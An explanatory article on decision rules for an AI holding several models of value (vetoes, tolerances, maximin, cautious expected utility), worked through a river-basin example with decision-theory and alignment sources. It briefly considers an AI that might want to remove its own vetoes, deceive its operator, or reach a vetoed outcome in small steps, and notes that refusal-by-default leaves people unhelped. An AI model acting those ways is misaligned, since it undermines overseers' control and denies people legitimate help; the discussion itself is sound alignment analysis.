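# Veto rules and other cautious ways for an AI to combine several models of value

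## The problem: one agent, several models of what is good

Decision-making under moral uncertainty is the problem of how to act well without knowing which account of right and wrong is correct. Catholic theologians argued over versions of it from the sixteenth century, and philosophers have taken it up again in recent decades. An AI system that acts on people's behalf also faces this problem, because it needs a standard for ranking its options, and the people who build it disagree about which standard is right and are mostly unsure of their own. They can give the system several standards, but it then needs a rule for turning the resulting rankings into one choice. These rules differ mostly in how cautious they are. Some block any action that is unacceptable by even one standard, while others let a large enough benefit outweigh any objection.

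### Where several models come from

The oldest source is moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government that knows every relevant fact about a carbon tax, including that it would make people alive now somewhat poorer and future people better off. The ministers still do not know whether to introduce it, because they are unsure how much the interests of future people count against those of present people, which more climate research would not resolve.

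Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a firefighting robot in a similar position. The robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, and it can save only one of two rooms. One room holds an unconscious patient, and the other holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. A theory of duties towards people in immediate danger favours saving the patient, and a theory that counts lives favours saving the insulin. Formally, each theory is a function that assigns a real number to every action. Each theory also has a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and the credences sum to 1.

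Some of this uncertainty may be permanent. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. The proofs show that certain small sets of plausible principles form a cycle. Together, the principles rank each future in a chain above the next, and the last above the first, so no consistent ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley proposes making the system's objectives uncertain, and he proves a lower limit on how uncertain they must be. In a cycle of *n* steps, at least one principle has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being violated, which is a quarter for a cycle of four.

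Whether the agent could ever learn which model is right also matters. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* defines the AI case as an agent with an uncertain utility function (a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes). Suppose a coin toss that nobody can ever check determines which of two utility functions is right. An agent that maximises expected utility will then behave exactly as if it were certain of one function, the average of the two. For such an agent, holding several models makes a difference only while evidence could still favour one of them. An agent that gives each model a veto need not behave as if it had a single averaged function.

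Machine learning is a second source of multiple models of value, and it doesn't depend on moral philosophy. Developers often teach a system what people want through a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score the system's outputs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. More comparisons can't distinguish two functions that imply the same preferences over everything raters could compare. This is harmless as long as every function that fits the data leads to the same action.

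With the limited data that developers have, the models soon disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five separate fine-tuning runs on each, and varying only the random seeds. On a summarisation task, the mid-sized models all predicted human preferences about equally well (69.3 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points). But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 candidate summaries, the picks differed more than half the time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and got widely varying scores for one short, correct answer about who created Superman. If a developer keeps all ten instead of picking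 one, the AI has ten models of what is good.

The third source is that people want different things. Training a single reward model on their conflicting judgements is itself a voting procedure. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that no group strongly dislikes over answers that a narrower majority backs. Developers can instead preserve the disagreement by using several reward models. In the experiments of *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), sets of only two to four distinct reward models often matched the split in people's votes better than any single model could.

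Developers have begun to ask explicitly for competence in this area. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants Claude to show judgement in its decisions "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

### Combining theories and combining people

All three sources produce a set of weighted scoring functions, but combining them can involve different operations, which Baum and Slavkovik (2025) separate in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Value aggregation merges several considerations, such as dignity and access to information, into one evaluation of an option. Uncertainty aggregation takes the evaluations that rival moral theories give under different guesses about the facts and averages them, weighted by probability. Choice aggregation turns several people's rankings into a collective choice. A further distinction cuts across these operations,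 between moral aggregation, which happens inside the agent's own reasoning about an option, and social aggregation, which happens between people whose judgements the agent has collected.

Their running example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Two considerations favour keeping it (it is in the public domain and historically important) and one counts against (it shows a naked child). The outcome depends on the rule for combining these considerations. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, only keeping the photograph passes. If any unfavourable consideration can veto an option, both options may fail, since removal suppresses a historical document. The system then needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option, asking a human or deferring.

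Baum and Slavkovik conclude that polling people cannot replace moral reasoning. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to record and weigh their views, and which procedure combines them. These are moral decisions, and they are often hidden inside a trained model.

Szabo and Modgil allow credences to stand either for one agent's confidence or for the share of a population that holds a view, and the choice affects how to read any weight. On the first reading, an objection based on a theory with weight 0.01 is a warning, but the theory is probably false. On the second, the objection comes from real people, one percent of the population, who may have a claim to protection however few they are. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a rule that suits the first may be a poor rule for the second.

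### The river-basin table

A *value model* is a function that scores actions or outcomes by one candidate account of what is good, which may be a moral theory, a learned reward function or a person's utility function. Its *weight* is its probability or share of influence. The *default action* is what the agent does when it accepts no other action. Eckersley lists several options for an agent torn between objectives, including doing nothing and asking for human supervision, and considers none of them ideal. The choice of default matters most when judging whether a rule would paralyse the agent.

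An action is *catastrophic* if it scores below a fixed, very low threshold on the true values, which the value models approximate, well or badly. So an action can be catastrophic even if every model scores it highly, and a terrible score from one model doesn't prove that an action is catastrophic. *Paralysis* means repeatedly taking the default action even though better, safe actions are available.

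Suppose an AI manages the water of a river basin and has four value models, one each for welfare, fairness, rights and nature. It can do nothing, which is the default, or carry out one of four plans.

| Action | Welfare (0.4) | Fairness (0.3) | Rights (0.2) | Nature (0.1) | Weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair canals | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 |
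| Upgrade one city's supply | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.55 |
| Raise the dam | 30 | 20 | 10 | -2 | 19.8 |
| Divert the river | 100 | 80 | 60 | -500 | 26 |

The last column multiplies each score by the model's weight and adds up the results. For an action *a*, with weights *w* and scores *s*:

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a)$$

For the diversion this gives 40 + 24 + 12 − 50 = 26. The *expected-value rule*, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, picks the action with the highest weighted average, so it picks the diversion. On the nature model the diversion is a disaster, but at a weight of 0.1 this subtracts 50 points, and the other three models add 76.

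The table alone doesn't show whether that is a mistake. If the nature model is right, the agent has done something terrible that it had been warned about, but if the model is wrong, refusing the diversion means giving up by far the best plan available.

### Scores without a common scale

The calculation also assumes that a point of welfare is worth as much as a point of nature, though nothing guarantees this. Many moral theories offer, at best, what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale, on which only the ratios between differences are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are scales of this kind, and they give different but equally correct numbers for the same temperature. Similarly, multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the theory. Its unit is therefore arbitrary, and the theory itself does not specify how to convert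 that unit into a rival theory's.

A small change of unit can change which option wins. Multiplying all of nature's scores by 1.11 leaves the theory the same on an interval scale, but it lowers the diversion's average to 20.5. The city upgrade then wins narrowly, with about 20.56. Only the product of weight and unit affects the sum, so careful work on the weights does little good if somebody chose the units casually.

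Even a natural-looking exchange rate between two moral theories can let one swamp the other. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden that sets total utilitarianism (maximize the sum of happiness) against average utilitarianism (maximize the average). A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If everybody starts with one unit of happiness, the average falls by half a unit while the total rises by 6 billion units. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, averaging across the two theories recommends the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916 percent confident in the average view.

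MacAskill and colleagues think sceptics go too far in concluding that such scores are never, or almost never, comparable, and they have good examples. In one, two versions of utilitarianism agree completely about human beings, but only one also counts the suffering of animals. Saving a human life surely matters equally on both, which fixes the exchange rate between their scores. For theories with no such overlap, they propose variance voting, which rescales the theories' scores to have equal variance, a measure of spread, before averaging them.

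Engineers have arrived at much the same remedy. A weighted sum remains the dominant way to train on several rewards, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which counts sensitivity to scale among its faults. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, train image generators on three rewards: one for general human preference, one for including what the prompt requests, and one for leaving out what does not belong. They subtract each reward's mean, divide by its standard deviation and add the results with equal weights. (A separate veto cancels any positive preference reward when a detector finds a known exploit.)

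Rescaling of this kind gives every theory equal influence, but it also erases the difference between a bad outcome and a catastrophic one. In the river basin example, dividing each column of the table by its standard deviation over the five actions shrinks nature's −500 to −2.5. The diversion now wins easily, with a weighted average of 2.17 against 0.61 for the dam, the runner-up. A score of −500,000 would also shrink to about −2.5, because that one score accounts for nearly all of the column's spread.

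How comparable the models' scores must be depends on the rule. Averaging needs comparable units but not comparable levels, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores raises every action's average by the same amount. A rule that uses the lowest score across models also needs comparable levels, which learned reward models do not automatically provide. They are usually trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data just as well. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum or median across several models meaningless, and they add a term to the training objective that pulls the scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero. A veto only compares an action's score with the default's on the same model, so it needs no exchange rate between models, at least as long as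 the rule makes no allowance for small losses.

The scores in the river-basin table have the same unit and zero point for all four models, except in sections that explicitly drop this assumption.

### Five positions

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed five main ways to choose from such a table. The veto view rules out any action that is unacceptable on even one value model, whatever its scores on the others. The maximin view selects the action whose lowest score across the models is highest. Robust satisficing selects the action that is good enough on the widest range of models. On the bargaining view, each model gets delegates in proportion to its weight, and the delegates trade and vote in a moral parliament. The expected-value view selects the action with the highest weighted average score and adds no special caution.

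## The veto view: act only if no value model objects

Several actions may draw no objection from any value model, so the veto view also needs a way to choose among them.

### The two-step rule

In the first step, the agent compares each action with the default, one value model at a time. It keeps the action only if no model scores it more than a fixed amount below the default. This amount is the *tolerance*, *t*. If *d* is the default action, the permitted actions are:

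$$P_t = \{\, a : s_i(a) \ge s_i(d) - t \ \text{ for every model } i \,\}$$

In the second step, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest weighted average. The weights don't affect the first step, so a model with a weight of 0.01 can exclude an action as easily as a model with a weight of 0.9.

In the river basin, doing nothing scores 0 on every model, so at zero tolerance any negative score is a veto. Negative scores on the nature model rule out the dam (−2) and the diversion (−500). Of the remaining options, the city upgrade has the highest average, 20.55 against 3.9 for the canals. A tolerance of 2 allows the dam, but its average of 19.8 is slightly below the city upgrade's, so the choice stays the same, even at a tolerance of 499. At 500 every option passes and the diversion wins with 26, as it does under the expected-value rule.

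A designer could also make the rule stricter than zero tolerance by requiring a gain under every model. If the minimum gain is 1 point, the city upgrade fails because it scores only 0.5 on nature. The agent repairs the canals instead and gives up 16.65 points of weighted average.

The default always passes because it can't score below itself, so the rule always returns an answer. If every other option fails, that answer may not be a good one.

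A zero-tolerance veto needs no exchange rate between models. A positive tolerance needs a unit for each model, so that a loss of 2 points means something, but a designer can set each model's tolerance separately. The second step, choosing among the permitted actions, still needs a common scale. If the exchange rates are wrong, the agent may miss the best permitted action, but it can't choose an action that a model has excluded.

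### Vetoes inside an AI's own planning

Some AI safety researchers have suggested building vetoes into the way an AI evaluates its own plans. They have in mind an AI that works somewhat like a brain and assembles each new plan from familiar pieces. It has learned how much reward to expect from each piece but not from the whole plan, so it has to combine its predictions for the pieces into one. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, the AI would predict a high reward for "saving lives" and a very low one for "causing a death".

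The AI could take the lowest prediction, the mean, the highest, or something in between. The lowest is the most cautious choice, since a single low prediction then gives the whole plan a low score. In the river-basin table, which has four scores per row, ranking the actions by their lowest score puts the canals first, ranking by the unweighted mean puts the dam first (14.5), and ranking by the highest score puts the diversion first. The two-step rule instead chooses the city upgrade, because it uses low scores only to exclude actions and then ranks the rest by their averages.

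The argument for this design is that it requires less of training. Developers might manage to give an AI a strong aversion to deceiving its operator. But the AI will have many other motives, and it is much harder to ensure that no combination of them ever outweighs the aversion. If the aversion has a veto, developers don't have to ensure this. Similarly, people often want a human assistant who feels torn about a task to do only what is clearly fine in every respect, or else to stop and ask.

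The proposal leaves open how negative a reaction must be to count as a veto. If mild unease is enough, the AI can hardly do anything, but if only extreme aversion counts, it will ignore some objections that matter. A capable AI might also want to remove the vetoes, so its developers would need it to value having them.

The outcome also depends on whether vetoes apply to the whole plan or to each part of it. Suppose the agent could raise the dam, which scores −2 on the nature model, and restore a wetland, which scores +3. The plan as a whole scores +1 on nature and passes. If each part needs approval, the dam's −2 blocks the plan. Judging each part separately is safer when the compensating benefit might never arrive, but it also rules out anything that, like surgery, does some harm to achieve a larger good of the same kind.

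A closely related suggestion is that an AI should act only when none of its value models rates the action as a loss. This can be less restrictive than the equivalent rule for an agent with a single utility function and a probability distribution over outcomes, which would refuse any action that might turn out worse than doing nothing. Nearly every action carries some remote chance of that, so the agent would never act, and its designers would have to settle for weighting losses more heavily than gains. The veto rule avoids this problem as long as each value model scores an action by its expected result. A tiny chance of harm then lowers the score a little and causes a veto only if the score falls below the default's.

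### The economics of staying put

Economists worked out most of this theory while studying people's reluctance to change. In 1986 Truman Bewley proposed an assumption he called inertia, which Ortoleva (2008) describes in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*. Bewley's decision-maker does not know the relevant probabilities and holds a set of candidate probability distributions, or priors. Under inertia, the decision-maker keeps the current option unless an alternative is better under every prior.

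Suppose a bet pays 100 dollars if it wins, and a person's priors put the chance of winning anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. If she holds cash, she will pay at most 40 dollars for the bet, because that is all it is worth on her most pessimistic prior. If she already owns the bet, she won't sell it for less than 60 dollars. At prices between 40 and 60 dollars, she keeps whatever she has.

Bewley left open how to choose when several alternatives beat the current option. Ortoleva has the agent combine the expected utilities from all the priors and rank these alternatives by the result. He also shows that such an agent can demand a premium for holding uncertain assets even if it isn't averse to risk itself. When the status quo is safe, comparing alternatives with it is enough to make the agent cautious.

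Bewley's agent has one set of values and many possible probabilities, while an AI with several value models has the reverse problem. The corresponding theory is in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002), a pseudonymous version of a paper by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that an agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. The paper drops this assumption and keeps the others. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Continuity requires that a preference which holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. The paper proves that, under a technical condition on the range of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when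 some set *U* of utility functions represents them in this way:

$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

The agent weakly prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* when every function in the set gives *p* at least as high an expected value. If the functions disagree, the agent has no preference either way. An agent that requires unanimity can therefore satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except completeness.

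The theorem also determines how far the set *U* can vary without changing the preferences. Functions in the set can be rescaled or have a constant added to them. Adding a weighted average of functions already in the set also changes nothing, so a fifth river-basin model that averaged welfare and nature would add no vetoes.

One motive for the paper was that some decision-makers are groups. A coalition whose members have different goals has a preference only when they agree. Economists judge social changes in a similar way when they ask whether anyone would be worse off. If each value model represents a person, a zero-tolerance veto permits only changes from the default that leave nobody worse off.

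Among the five actions in the river basin, all four models agree on the ranking of only two of the ten pairs. They all rank repairing the canals and upgrading the city's supply above doing nothing. But the welfare model ranks the city upgrade above the canal repairs, while the other three rank it below. An agent that requires unanimity therefore also needs a default action and a way to choose among the options that every model ranks above it.

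Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, built a theory of choice around both, and they derived it from simpler axioms in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). For a finite set of options, the later version needs three axioms:

- As long as the default is the same, choices are consistent. Taking away options that the agent would not have chosen does not change its choice.
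- If the agent would leave *x* for *y*, then it would keep *y* if *y* were the default and the same options were available.
- If the default is so poor that the agent would leave it whatever else was on offer, the agent chooses as though there were no default.

An agent satisfies all three exactly when there is a list of criteria for which it discards every option that scores below the default on any criterion, then picks the remaining option with the highest total score. This is the two-step rule with zero tolerance. The rule's weights can be built into the criteria, because multiplying each criterion by its weight changes the totals but not which options are vetoed.

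Each time one of these agents leaves a default, the total goes up, so no series of voluntary moves can return it to where it started. This answers a common worry about incomplete preferences, that someone could lead the agent through a series of trades that leaves it with less than it had at the start.

But Masatlioglu and Ok set out to describe people, and the behaviour they describe is usually regarded as a bias. In one experiment they cite, about half of the participants chose the first of two goods when they started with neither. When the experimenter gave participants the first good and offered to swap it for the second, about 90 percent kept it. The theorem shows that such a policy can be consistent, but a developer who wants an AI to follow it still has to explain why the default deserves the advantage.

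### Whether a weighted average can do the same job

A developer might hope to get vetoes without a separate first step, by giving every model a weight and setting a high pass mark. A lemma from Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, a paper on systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, settles when this works. Each model gives the action a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means a veto, and the action passes if the weighted sum reaches the pass mark *τ*. Some vetoed action can get through exactly when

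$$\tau \le W - \min_i w_i$$

where *W* is the total of the weights. The right-hand side is the largest total weight left after removing one model. The proof is short. A vetoed action has a zero from at least one model, so it does best when only the model with the smallest weight gives a zero and all the others give a 1. Its sum is then the right-hand side. If the pass mark is no higher than that, this action gets through, and if the mark is higher, no vetoed action can reach it.

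With three models of weight 1, for example, a vetoed action can score at most 2, so a pass mark of 2.5 preserves every veto and a pass mark of 2 preserves none. With the river-basin weights, the mark has to be above 0.9, which is so demanding that an action scoring 0.9 on all four models would fail even though none of them objects. If the smallest weight were 0.01, the mark would have to be above 0.99.

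The imitation also fails for objections just short of a veto. If the pass mark is 0.91 and the nature model scores an action 0.2 while the other models score it 1, the weighted sum is 0.92 and the action passes.

Without an upper limit on the scores, even this much is impossible, because a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. In the river-basin table, a designer could block the diversion by changing its nature score from −500 to −555, which lowers its average to 20.5, just below the city upgrade. But if a later version of the plan scored 200 on welfare instead of 100, its average would rise by 40 points and it would win again. If a developer wants vetoes, it is simpler to program them as vetoes and use the average only to choose among the remaining options.

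### Same values, different defaults

The veto rule treats the default differently from every other action, so two agents with identical value models and weights can choose differently because they have different defaults. Making each river-basin action the default in turn, at zero tolerance, gives these results:

| Default action | Other actions that pass | Choice | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---:|
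| Do nothing | Canals, city upgrade | City upgrade | 20.55 |
| Repair canals | None | Canals | 3.9 |
| Upgrade one city's supply | None | City upgrade | 20.55 |
| Raise the dam | None | Dam | 19.8 |
| Divert the river | None | Diversion | 26 |

Only the first agent ever moves. The second keeps repairing canals, since switching to the city upgrade would lower fairness from 4 to 1.

The last row is the most worrying. Suppose an AI takes over a basin where the river already runs through the diversion, and its developers have made the existing arrangement the AI's default. The welfare, fairness and rights models each exclude every alternative, so the diversion continues, even though the nature model gives it −500. If the nature model is right, the veto rule is now keeping a catastrophe in place. Masatlioglu and Ok's third axiom doesn't help, because it covers only defaults that the agent would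 always leave, and here no alternative is acceptable to all four models.

People also tend to favour the default. Ortoleva cites an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave participants a bet with unknown odds, then offered to exchange it for another. People usually avoid unknown odds, but these participants tended to keep their bet even when the alternative had known odds. A veto rule likewise favours the default, even when another option is safer or the agent understands it better.

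The order in which options arrive can also matter. Suppose the agent starts from doing nothing, and the canal repairs become possible a year before the city upgrade. The agent accepts the repairs. If they then become its new default, it turns down the city upgrade and stays at 3.9 for good, while an agent offered the city upgrade first would be at 20.55.

A defender of the rule can reply that developers choose an AI's default, whereas people inherit their status quo. Developers can permanently fix the comparison point at the state of the world before the AI did anything. The agent with the canals would then compare the city upgrade with doing nothing, find that no model objects, and switch if it still could. For a single agent whose actions are reversible, the result would no longer depend on order. However, the fairness model could no longer veto a change merely because it ranks that change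 below the current situation.

A veto rule can't be any safer than the fixed default it compares actions against, and the value models do not determine what that default should be. "Doing nothing" is ambiguous once a system is already running. If the system has diverted a river, doing nothing might mean keeping the river in its new channel or closing the gates. Developers who interpret it differently will build agents that reach different outcomes. Where the value models stand for people, whoever benefits from the chosen default also gets a veto over leaving it.

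### Small harms that add up

Zero tolerance is harsh because it excludes the dam over a loss of 2 points on one model, despite large gains on the other three. A small positive tolerance seems a sensible remedy, and Masatlioglu and Ok give an example in which a consumer accepts a loss of up to a set amount of each good. As those amounts grow without limit, the consumer becomes an ordinary maximiser who ignores the default.

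But even a small tolerance removes a useful property of the rule. At zero tolerance, if *y* is acceptable when the default is *x*, and *z* is acceptable when the default is *y*, then *z* is also acceptable when the default is *x*. With a positive tolerance this can fail, because each step can use the full tolerance and the combined loss can then exceed it.

Suppose the tolerance is 2, and each year brings one proposal with the same scores as the dam. Each proposal lowers the nature score by 2 points, which is just within the limit, and has a far better average score than doing nothing, so the agent accepts it. The result becomes next year's default. If the losses add up, the nature score has fallen by 200 points after 100 steps, though no step triggered a veto. After 250 steps it has fallen by 500, the same loss as the diversion, which the rule would have vetoed as a single proposal.

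An agent that plans in stages could end up making the whole diversion this way. If the diversion is divided into 250 equal parts, each part lowers the nature score by 2 points and has a weighted average of about 0.1, so each part passes the veto rule and beats doing nothing. The agent could do this without trying to get around the rule, since ordinary engineering projects also proceed in stages.

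The remedy is a budget for the total. The agent keeps the original starting point and records how each model's score has changed since then, over all its actions so far. It accepts a new action only if no model's running total falls below −*B*, where *B* is the budget:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta s_i(a_k) \ge -B \quad \text{for every model } i$$

Here *Δs* is the change an action makes to a model's score. With a budget of 20, the agent can accept ten of the yearly proposals, and the nature model rules out the eleventh. The agent can also keep a limit on each step to prevent large, sudden losses.

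The formula lets gains offset losses. If the agent restores a wetland worth 6 points, it can accept three more dams. That is reasonable if the nature model assigns equal value to the old habitat and the new, but it may allow too much damage if the model overrates restoration. A stricter version counts only losses, so the budget never refills. A long-lived agent will eventually use it up and return to zero tolerance for losses.

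Budgets also have to cover everyone who can do the same kind of damage. If a company runs 100 copies of the agent in one river basin, each with a budget of 20, together they can do 2,000 points of damage to nature while every copy stays within its limit. The copies need a shared budget, and somebody has to decide whose past actions count against it, and which ones.

### Firm limits in published rules for AI models

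AI companies already combine prohibitions with weighing in the rules they publish for their models, though they do not give every value a veto. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the revised version is organised: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The firm boundaries work like a veto, while considering consequences requires judging how much harm is likely and what might justify it.

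In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the new version left the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. Outside the red lines, the five values often conflict, and he describes the document as "necessarily about trade-offs". Some of its principles are at the top level, called root, where instructions can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override principles at the lower user level. Guidelines are weaker still, and context alone can be enough to set them aside.

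In terms of the two-step rule, the first step is a short list of prohibitions that OpenAI wrote in advance, and the second step covers everything else. This avoids the harshest consequence of a universal veto, because a slight loss on one of the five values does not rule an answer out. But it also protects against less. If nobody thought to list a harmful action, only the model's weighing of consequences can rule it out, and a large apparent benefit can outweigh the harm.

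The list can also change. In the October revision, OpenAI moved one principle, that models should control and communicate side effects, from root to user level, so a user can now switch it off. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The revision also added a note that models should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This rules out one way an agent could do in pieces what it may not do at once, but it does not limit the total harm from actions that are each permitted.

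Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Either approach can include firm limits, and their wording matters. If every limit forbids something, a model can satisfy all of them at once by declining to act, just as the default always passes the two-step rule. A limit that requires action can remove this guarantee. For example, a model that must always warn people in danger and never reveal private information will eventually face a case where it can't do both. Wording every limit as a prohibition prevents such conflicts, but it doesn't protect people who are harmed because the model refused to help.

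## The maximin view: choose the action whose worst score is highest

A veto rule needs a default action, and agents with different defaults can make different choices from the same options. Maximin has no default. The agent finds each action's lowest score across the value models and takes the action for which that score is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_i s_i(a)$$

The lowest scores in the river-basin table are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the canals, 0.5 for the city upgrade, −2 for the dam and −500 for the diversion, so the agent repairs the canals. The city upgrade has a weighted average of 20.55, compared with 3.9 for the canals, but the agent rejects it because its lowest score is half a point lower.

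If doing nothing is available and scores 0 on every model, maximin never picks an action that a zero-tolerance veto would exclude. Any such action scores below 0 on at least one model, so its lowest score is worse than that of doing nothing. The veto rule ranks the remaining actions by weighted average, while maximin ranks them by their lowest score and doesn't use the weights.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

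Economists know maximin mainly as a rule for uncertain facts. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler described an agent with one utility function *u* and a set *C* of candidate probability distributions over states of the world. The agent values an act *f* at its expected utility under the least favourable distribution:

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP$$

They proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms, two of which depart from ordinary expected utility theory. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same sure outcome does not reverse the preference between them, while the usual independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

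Bewley's decision-maker won't buy the earlier 100-dollar bet for more than 40 dollars or sell it for less than 60. A maximin agent values the bet at 40 dollars whether or not she owns it, so she would sell it for 41. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* derives both kinds of behaviour from a single set of probability distributions. Choosing one act over another is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value across the set is at least as high. The second criterion, maximin, ranks the many pairs of acts that the first, unanimity, leaves unranked.

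An AI with several value models needs to take the minimum over utility functions instead. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) discusses a theory of this kind by Fabio Maccheroni, in which a lottery's value is the lowest expected utility that any function in a set assigns to it. On Maccheroni's interpretation, the most pessimistic of the decision-maker's selves "gets the upper hand over the others".

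The two versions treat accidents differently. Suppose the canal repairs carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collapse that would lower welfare by 1,000 points. The welfare model scores actions by their expected results, so its score for the repairs drops from 5 to 4. The lowest score across the models is still 1, so the agent still repairs the canals. An agent that took the minimum over states of the world would score the repairs at about −995 and would not carry them out.

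Maximin over values can also favour tossing a coin. Suppose that, for the firefighting robot in the burning hospital, one theory gives 10 points to saving the patient and 0 to saving the insulin, and the other theory gives the reverse. Either choice has a lowest score of 0, but a fair coin toss has an expected score of 5 on both theories. Once the coin has landed, following the result has a lowest score of 0, so maximin favours another toss unless the robot has committed in advance to the result.

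### Cautious expected utility

Maccheroni's rule compares one function's utilities with another's, so it needs a common scale. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid this for choices about money. They use the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a given utility function ranks equal to a lottery. Their agent has a set *W* of utility functions, all of which rank more money above less, and values a lottery *p* at its lowest certainty equivalent:

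$$V(p) = \inf_{v \in W} c(p, v), \qquad c(p,v) = v^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[v]\big)$$

Suppose a lottery pays nothing or 10,000 dollars with equal chances, and the agent thinks a fair valuation could be anywhere from 3,500 to 4,500 dollars. She will pay at most 3,500 dollars, the lowest of these valuations. Each utility function gives a value in dollars, so the values can be compared without converting one function's utility into another's.

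The theory explains a well-known pattern in people's choices. Most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But when both chances of winning are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. More than half of the 95 participants in one experiment made this pair of choices, which expected utility theory rules out. Two utility functions are enough to reproduce the pattern if each option is judged by its lowest value. A sure 3,000 is worth 3,000 under every function, while in the paper's example the 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth only 2,904 under one of them, so the sure sum is chosen. In the second choice, the other function gives the lower values, which are 535 for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000, so the larger prize is chosen.

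An agent also arrives at cautious expected utility by starting from unanimity and adding the rule "when in doubt, go with certainty". Whenever the functions don't all rank a lottery at least as high as a sure sum, the agent takes the sum. Only one complete ranking follows this rule. According to *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a cautious ranking is the least risk-averse ranking that is at least as risk-averse as every member of the set. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) explains both loss aversion and people's attachment to what they already own as caution by someone unsure which utility function to use.

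To apply this idea, an AI needs something to use in place of money. Suppose that on all four river-basin models, more canal repairs are better and twice the repairs are worth twice as much. The agent can then measure every action in canal programmes. The city upgrade is worth 10 programmes on welfare (50 divided by 5) but a quarter of one on fairness, so its lowest value is 0.25. The canal programme is worth 1 on every model, so maximin chooses it. Changing a model's unit has no effect, because it multiplies both numbers in the division by the same factor.

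But if the agent measures in city upgrades instead, the canals are worth only a tenth of an upgrade on the welfare model, and the city upgrade wins with a worst score of 1. The yardstick has the same value on every model, as a sure sum of money does, so caution never counts against it. Money is an obvious yardstick for financial choices, but there may be no obvious one for comparing theories of what is good, and the designer's choice of yardstick can then decide which action wins.

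### How scaling changes the winner

Without a common scale, maximin depends heavily on where each model's zero is set. If the nature model's scores were all 10 points higher, the dam would score 30, 20, 10 and 8. Its lowest score would then be higher than the lowest score of any of the other four actions, and the agent would raise the dam instead of repairing the canals.

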